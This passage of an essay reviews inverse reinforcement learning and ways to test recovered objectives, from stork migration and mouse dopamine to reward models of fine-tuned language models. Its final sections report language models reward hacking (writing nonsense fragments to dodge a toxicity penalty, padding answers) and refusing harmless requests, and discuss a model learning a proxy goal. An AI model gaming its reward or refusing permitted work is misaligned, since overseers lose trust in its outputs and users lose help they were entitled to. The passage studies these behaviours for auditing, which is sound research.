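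The evidence for more than one temperature is strong within this family of models, since the best model with a single temperature scored 179 points worse. The evidence for a fourth reward class is weak, since three classes scored only 1.75 points worse. The penalty uses the 140 tracks as the sample size. If it used the 10,343 steps, three classes would score about 28 points better than four. The model assigns whole tracks to classes, which is a reason to count tracks, but the fourth class depends on this choice and contains six tracks, so it needs confirmation from other birds.

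The theorem also doesn't cover this analysis. With 12 combinations and 7,893 cells, a track would need 189,431 daily steps, or about 519 years, to meet the theorem's length condition, while the average track had 74. Shorter tracks may be enough, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the theorem also requires all 12 combinations to occur, and three were practically empty. The team also estimated the transition probabilities from the same tracks and assumed a discount factor of 0.95 a day.

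In their simulations with two rewards, two temperatures and 300 tracks of 100 steps, the method recovered the rewards and temperatures well. It was much worse at sorting individual tracks, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and needed 1,000 steps to reach 0.97. The team tested the choice of K and H only on tracks of 1,000 steps, where it was right 90 to 100 per cent of the time. The general pattern among the storks is therefore more reliable than any one bird's label. That pattern is still hard to interpret for the two south-western classes, because the direct birds mostly had a low temperature and the birds that stopped more often mostly had a high one.

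Birds with higher temperatures also tended to be further along the route than others of their class on the same date. Zhu and colleagues connect this with earlier studies in which the leaders of a flock searched irregularly for rising air and the followers copied them. Those birds were circling within a single thermal, and daily fixes can't capture movement at that scale. A simpler explanation is that the high-temperature birds stayed put on fewer days, which would by itself put them ahead.

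Zhu and colleagues' clearest result was that, after adjusting for sex and calendar year, each additional year of age lowered the probability of belonging to the direct south-western class by 5.5 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 9.2) and raised the probability of belonging to the northern class by 10.8 points (5.3 to 16.3). Older storks in this sample were more likely to stay north, as they were in Portugal, where the share of birds that migrated to Africa fell from 98 per cent in their first year to 33 per cent in their third.

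This doesn't show that individual storks change as they age. The data include a first autumn for all 79 birds, but the 61 later autumns come only from birds that survived and kept a working tag. If long journeys kill more birds, the older group will contain more northern ones even if no stork changes its habits. Following the same birds from year to year would help separate the two explanations.

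A real change within individual birds could still have causes other than preference. Zhu and colleagues mention the hypothesis that dominant older birds can secure enough food to stay, and cite a study in which adults at landfill sites ate nearly four times as much as juveniles in the best feeding areas. A young stork might like the north just as much as an older one but leave because it can't get enough food there or doesn't yet know where the food is. The model assumes that every bird has the same surroundings and accurate beliefs about them, so either disadvantage would appear in its results as a preference for the south.

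## How to test whether a recovered objective is real

A falling stone accelerates towards the ground at 9.8 metres per second squared. An observer who assumes the Newtonian law can explain this with φ = −9.8z, where z is the stone's height in metres. This utility rises towards the ground and fits every drop and throw. Moreno-Bote's formula would also supply a reward that makes falling the best plan. Few people would say that the stone wants to be on the ground, so a good fit alone can't justify saying that a lion wants to be at a waterhole.

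A falling stone that lands on a shelf stays there, however close it is to the edge, while a thirsty animal stopped by a fence looks for a gap. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground but can't walk doesn't help us predict anything that gravity doesn't already predict. By the philosopher Daniel Dennett's criterion, we are justified in treating a system as if it had goals when doing so helps us predict what it does. Two groups have turned this idea into a calculation.

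### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two accounts of the same behaviour. A device maps what it senses directly to what it does. An agent has a utility function and chooses actions that serve it. If the observer starts out thinking both equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | data) = M_agent/(M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the recorded actions, averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and M_device is the same average over all the devices.

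One test compares a device account and an agent account of a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device account, each action depends only on the triangle's last action and on what is in the cell ahead, which gives 24 possible contexts. After n visits to a context, of which nᵢ led to action i, the predicted probability of action i is (nᵢ + 1)/(n + 4). In the agent account, the triangle's goal is to reach one of the balloons, and it takes a best step towards that balloon with probability 1 − ε. The observer averages over every ε from 0 to 1.

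The table gives minus the logarithm of each account's probability, so the lower number is the better explanation:

| Track | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in a circle for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

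A difference of d between the columns means odds of e^d to 1. The direct walk to a balloon favours the agent account by about 940 to 1, and the clumsy walk by about 100,000 to 1. The clumsy walk is stronger evidence because that balloon was hard to reach, and a reactive rule would rarely get there. Guessing evenly among the four directions would score 138.6 on the random track, which is better than either account's score. The formula still divides all the probability between the two accounts, and it gives the device 92 per cent.

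The result depends on which devices and goals the observer considers. On another track, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device account scored 64.5, where lower is better. An agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, so the triangle looked like a device. An agent that could change its goal scored 30.3, which reversed the result. In both comparisons, the odds favored the better-scoring account by at least a trillion to one.

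The agent account also had an advantage, because its planner knew the whole map while the device could see only one cell ahead. If devices can be any computer program, Armstrong and Mindermann's fixed-rule explanation returns, since a device can contain both the goal and the planner and be only slightly longer than the agent's description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising slow programs, but this penalty doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so everything may look like an agent. They would compensate by doubling the penalty on complicated goals, but the data don't determine how large that correction should be.

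They accept that their definition is relative to the observer. They use Dennett's thermostat as a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that they tested the method only in small gridworlds, and attempts a related measurement in more complex environments.

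### How much a goal helps prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. They take a utility U and construct the soft-optimal policy π_b for it, where b is the inverse of the temperature κ. They then measure how much better this policy predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does:

MEG = max over b of E[Σₜ (ln π_b(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/k))]

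MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, k is the number of available actions, and the average E is over the agent's actual behaviour.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let U be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best-fitting b is ln 2, which predicts exactly 80 per cent. The average log-probability of the mouse's choice is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. The score also measures the evidence against coin-tossing. Twenty choices by the first mouse typically add up to about 3.9, or odds of 47 to 1.

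Multiplying U by a constant, even a negative one, doesn't change the score, because the method tries every b. A mouse that runs away from cheese 80 per cent of the time therefore also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

A weakness of MEG is that it can give a falling stone the maximum score. If an analyst treats the direction of the stone's acceleration as a choice among k directions, the stone gets this score because it always accelerates in the best direction for a utility that increases towards the ground. MEG compares a goal with random behaviour, whereas Orseau's method compares it with a mechanical rule, which is the more relevant alternative for a stone.

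MacDermott and colleagues themselves raise the related objection that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any agent that never varies its actions is perfectly goal-directed towards performing those actions. If the analyst leaves out the variable the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. The calculation also requires running other policies in the agent's environment, so a record of a wild animal's movements isn't enough without a simulator.

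Searching for the utility with the highest score can also return the wrong goal. In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a windy grid to reach a rewarded region, which researchers enlarged in steps. The agent always behaved optimally, but its score for the true reward fell as the region grew, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The highest score over all utilities stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares explained its behaviour better than the true one. Similarly, an animal that would drink anywhere along a lake but always walks to the nearest point on the shore could appear to want only that point.

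MacDermott's team also prove that a means to a goal can score at least as high as the goal itself. Suppose an animal's choices can affect whether it drinks only by changing where it is at nightfall. The animal then scores at least as high for its position at nightfall as for drinking. This helps detect agents whose final goal lies far in the future, but it also means that a high score for a place doesn't show that the animal values the place for its own sake.

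### What different tests can show

Researchers test recovered objectives in several ways, listed here roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

| Test | What a pass makes unlikely | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the same tracks | An objective that contradicts the data | Almost any behaviour model with a suitable reward |
| Prediction of unseen tracks | A model that has fitted noise | A record of the agent's habits, or a value mistaken for a reward |
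| Prediction in a changed environment | A mere record of habits | Rewards whose differences the change doesn't reveal |
| Agreement with an independent measurement | An objective that exists only in the model | A measurement of something related to reward |
| Recovery of an objective known in advance | A method that fails on this kind of agent | A method that fails on other kinds |

The ranking is only a guide, since a precise prediction of how a lion responds to a new fence would be better evidence than a weak correlation with a brain signal. Recovering a known objective mainly tests the method, so success with a simulated lion doesn't show what a real lion wants.

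The white stork analysis was judged by how well it fit the same tracks used to infer the objective. The lion and shearwater maps had stronger support because the inferred attractors lay near waterholes and coasts, whose locations the method hadn't been given. But nobody had measured how much the animals valued those places.

Changing the environment helps test a recovered reward because rewards that fit the observed behaviour equally well can make completely different predictions about anything else, as the five rewards for the animal moving between two places did.

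### Routes on roads and at sea

Most studies of route choice test predictions on unseen trips. The Google Maps model built by Barnes and co-workers improved a measure of route quality, which is the result that matters for a navigation service. But the improvement is weaker evidence about why drivers choose their routes. A reward that penalizes each road according to how often drivers avoid it can predict well without showing whether they dislike the road's hills, traffic or surface. Such a model couldn't predict whether resurfacing the road would increase traffic.

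In 2018 Hirakawa and co-workers used IRL to fill gaps in seabird tracks. An analyst can test such a method by hiding part of a complete track and comparing the reconstruction with the real path. The difficulty depends on how far the bird could have strayed during the gap. Suppose a bird flies at no more than 40 km/h and two fixes taken an hour apart are 38 km from each other. The bird can't have strayed more than about 6 km from the line between them, so a straight line will do nearly as well as any model of what the bird wants. If the fixes are 10 km apart, the bird could have strayed about 19 km, which leaves a model more room to improve on a straight line.

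*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) applies a harder test to Arctic shipping routes. It freezes each recovered reward, trains a new agent on it from scratch, and counts how often that agent reaches goals kept out of the original training:

| Source of the reward or policy | Episodes that reach the goal |
|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL | 59.1% |
| Adversarial IRL with a hidden context variable | 59.2% |
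| Score from GAIL's classifier | 61.7% |
| Policy trained alongside the hidden-context reward | 4.2% |
| Random actions | 8.9% |

A recovered reward can be useful even when the policy learned with it performs worse than a random one. This supports the usual argument for learning a reward instead of copying behaviour.

But GAIL's result shows that an agent can pass this test even when no one has recovered what the ships' operators want. A perfectly trained GAIL classifier contains no reward, but one trained in practice evidently retains enough information to guide a new agent to its goal. GAIL's average varied more between runs, by about 11 percentage points, so its small lead over adversarial IRL means little. Reaching a goal also doesn't show that an agent travels the way ships do, and the ranking of the models changed substantially when the study scored how realistic their full routes were.

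The reward from adversarial IRL passed a clearer test of a changed environment when the simulated four-legged ant lost the use of two legs.

### Dopamine in mice

Nobody can look up an animal's true objective, so an independent measurement of reward would be useful. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared an inferred reward with dopamine, a brain chemical that carries reward-related signals. The data came from mice freely exploring an arena with no food or other explicit reward. A depth camera recorded the mice, and software divided their movement into short units such as grooming or sniffing. The team treated the current unit as the state and the next unit as the action, with ten states and ten actions, and analysed 159 sequences. Another group had measured dopamine during the recordings in the dorsolateral striatum, a part of the brain involved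 in selecting actions.

Most IRL methods assign a single reward to each action in each state. Wu and colleagues infer a distribution of rewards instead, because dopamine varies even when a mouse makes the same transition. Matching average total rewards can't determine the spread of that distribution, so they use a stricter comparison. For any z, the mouse's behaviour should be at least as likely as the imitating policy's to earn a total reward above z. They fit the reward distribution to reduce violations of this condition, while training the imitating policy to increase them.

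The inferred average reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine, so a linear fit explains about 9 per cent of the variation in dopamine. This is modest, but the method used no brain data to infer the reward. A version that allowed skewed rewards gave the best results, and it also matched the shape of the dopamine distribution better than Bayesian IRL did.

The correlation is hard to interpret because dopamine may not measure reward itself. A long-standing theory holds that it signals prediction error, meaning how much better things turn out than the animal expected:

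δ = r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The prediction error δ is the reward plus a shaping term, so behaviour alone can't show which of the two an inferred quantity is. For an agent that follows the soft Bellman equation, the average δ for an action equals κ·ln π(a | s), the temperature times the logarithm of the action's probability. If dopamine signals the prediction error and a mouse follows this equation, dopamine would depend on how often the mouse makes each transition, and an observer could predict it by counting transitions. A correlation between inferred reward and dopamine would therefore be better evidence for a recovered reward if the inferred reward predicted dopamine more accurately than those counts do.

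The group that recorded the mice had already provided some independent support by showing that a simulated agent using dopamine as its reward reproduced the animals' transitions. A more direct test of the connection would be to change dopamine after a particular movement and check whether the inferred reward for that movement changes too.

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on a 5 by 5 grid with a known reward. Two corners had high rewards, but one was unreliable, with a standard deviation as large as its mean. A risk-averse agent chose the reliable corner in 9 of 10 demonstrations. The method found both corners and identified the unreliable one. Bayesian IRL did not find the difference in variance, and it wrongly assigned a high reward to another part of the grid.

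The method succeeds partly because it assumes risk aversion and the agent was in fact risk-averse. An observer who assumed that the agent cared only about average reward would have to explain its avoidance of the unreliable corner by inferring a lower average reward there. The researchers say the reward they recover is compatible with the behaviour under their assumptions, but they do not claim it is the only one.

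### Mice whose goals change

A mouse may look for water, explore and return home within one recording, so a single fixed reward may not describe its behavior. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) models a mouse in a maze as switching among several strategies, each with its own reward.

They first learn a set of features f(s, a) from the transition probabilities, then assume that all the mouse's strategies combine these same features in different proportions. Its state-action value is

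Q(s, a, t) = f(s, a)·u(t)

where t identifies the strategy or the time. They find the weights u(t) that make the recorded actions most likely. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state then leaves the weights of the reward itself. In a simulated grid with nine tasks, each with a different rewarded location, they could compare the recovered rewards with the true ones. They also applied the model to real mice in a maze, and report that the shared features explain how behaviour varies between tasks and over time.

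For real mice, that is evidence that the model fits the behaviour, and a reward that can change over time fits more easily than a fixed one. The shared features limit this flexibility because the analyst can't invent a new feature for each strategy. But the same u(t) gives a different reward for every assumed discount factor, so the description of behaviour is better supported than the rewards. A stronger test would be to infer the rewards from some parts of the maze, block a corridor, and predict the mouse's new route.

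### Language models with a known reward

Developers often train language models with a reward they have on file, so researchers can compare a recovered reward with the real one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer. They then adjust the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If this training works perfectly, the new model's probability of response y to prompt x is

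π₁(y | x) = π₀(y | x)·exp(R(x, y)/κ)/Z(x)

Here π₀ is the original model, R the reward, κ the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

R(x, y) = κ·ln[π₁(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + κ·ln Z(x)

Inferring a fine-tuned language model's reward is easier than inferring what an animal wants. If the analyst treats each response as one action, no later state follows it, so the reward can't be confused with a shaping term. The original model provides a baseline, like the passive dynamics in Dvijotham and Todorov's method. Perfect data would leave only the scale κ and a constant for each prompt undetermined, and the constant doesn't affect which response is better.

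The formula produces a reward for any pair of models that give every response a positive probability, even if someone made the second by copying text or altering the first at random. So, as with the falling stone, finding a reward that explains the difference doesn't show that the model is pursuing it. The informative step is comparing the recovered reward with the known one.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then looked for a reward that scored non-toxic text above toxic text by a wide margin. On 500 test sentences, the recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic text correctly 84.15 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 88.52 per cent for the larger.

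These figures may be weak evidence about the models' objectives. The team describe drawing the training examples for the reward from 1,500 sentences that already had toxicity labels. Anyone can train a toxicity classifier from such labels without observing a trained model. The recovered rewards also slightly outperformed the true reward at predicting the labels, as one would expect if they had learned from the labels. To avoid this problem, the team would have to infer the reward only from text that the two versions of the model wrote.

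The study also gives an example of ambiguity. The team saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of training, and eight of these rewards sorted sentences about equally well, though some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength because a developer can choose among them, but it is a reason for caution when the aim is to find out what the model's objective is.

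Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use pairs of responses, one from the trained model and one from the original. Their Bayesian method infers a range of plausible rewards and then predicts which response came from the trained model:

| Task | Model with 1 billion parameters | Model with 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxicity | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| Being helpful | 72.5% | 72.9% |

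Guessing would score 50 per cent, but even a perfect reward might not score 100. Before training, the smaller models in the study wrote toxic text for only about 12 to 26 per cent of high-risk prompts, so many pairs contain two harmless responses. On a separate task, scoring single texts for toxicity, the larger model's recovered reward reached 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

Bou and colleagues feed in the data over five rounds, using each round's result as the starting point for the next. The range of plausible rewards shrinks greatly, which they interpret as evidence that the method reduces non-identifiability. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so the extra rounds can help only by adding data or improving the approximation.

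The approximation also treats the uncertainties in the reward weights as independent. In the earlier example of two routes to water, the data determined only the difference between two costs. Such an approximation would report a narrow range for each cost, although both could rise together without affecting the fit. A narrow range therefore doesn't prove that the data identify the reward.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report the closest agreement with known rewards. They gave a scoring network one response from the trained model and four from the original, and trained it to pick out the trained model's response. All five responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels and doesn't need to be calculated. The original was a language model with 7 billion parameters, and they repeated the procedure for five known reward models.

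The recovered and true rewards ranked two responses in the same order 83.8 to 87.8 per cent of the time, and their rank correlations were between 0.81 and 0.89. The top 10 per cent of responses under each reward overlapped by 89 to 93 per cent. This overlap matters because further training pushes a model towards high-scoring responses. Raising the number of pairs from 5,000 to 50,000 improved the rank correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, but larger samples added little.

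### Retraining on the recovered reward

All three groups also retrained the original models on their recovered rewards. If a recovered reward is as good as the true one, the retrained model should behave like the model trained on the true reward.

| Study | Training on the true reward | Training on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues, smaller model | 6.71% toxic responses | 6.15% |
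| Joselowitz and colleagues, larger model | 22.16% toxic responses | 22.29% |
| Beigi and colleagues | true reward of 4.55 | 4.41 |

The larger model in the first study is a weak test. Training on the true reward barely changed how often it wrote toxic responses, which was 23.65 per cent of the time beforehand, so a recovered reward that did very little would have nearly matched that result. In the smaller model, which started at 12.38 per cent, the recovered reward cut toxicity by about half.

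The original model in Beigi and colleagues' study scored 2.15, so training on the recovered reward achieved about 94 per cent of the possible gain. When another language model, GPT-4, compared responses, it chose the retrained model's 45.8 to 49.2 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no preference. Imitating the trained model's responses scored only 3.78. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the pairs without producing a separate reward, scored 4.52, slightly better than the recovered reward. As with GAIL and the ships, reproducing behaviour doesn't require an explicit account of the objective.

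Training a model on a recovered reward can also reveal errors that the reward's accuracy does not. Bou and colleagues found that rewards from the second round onwards reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". This is reward hacking, in which a model scores highly by exploiting a flaw in the reward. In a comparison of one round with five, accuracy on pairs was almost the same, at 76.0 and 75.2 per cent. The original and trained models had both written mostly sensible text, so the pairs gave little information about how to score nonsense. Retraining led the model to write responses unlike those in the data, and the recovered reward scored them wrongly.

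A measure of uncertainty might help detect this. Bou's team found a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty of a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. But in their linear model, the uncertainty is a weighted sum of the squared features, which is itself a kind of distance, so much of the correlation follows from the formula. The team got more independent evidence by inserting irrelevant keywords into prompts. Uncertainty distinguished the affected responses with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, while a standard toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58.

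Beigi and colleagues then split the recovered reward into features and looked for those unusually active in known cases of reward hacking, such as padding an answer or refusing a harmless request. When they penalised these features and retrained the model, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent.

This shows that training on the features changes the model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the features were part of the model's original objective, since penalising refusal phrases would probably reduce refusals wherever the phrases came from. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 known examples of hacking, so it is poorly suited to finding unanticipated exploits.

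Even perfect recovery of the training reward would not establish what the trained model pursues in other situations. Suppose a developer rewards a model for harmless answers, and the model learns to produce answers that sound polite. The two objectives lead to the same responses as long as polite answers are harmless, so retraining the same original model on similar prompts can't distinguish them. A better test would be to choose prompts for which the polite answer is harmful, and record a prediction based on the recovered reward before seeing the model's response.
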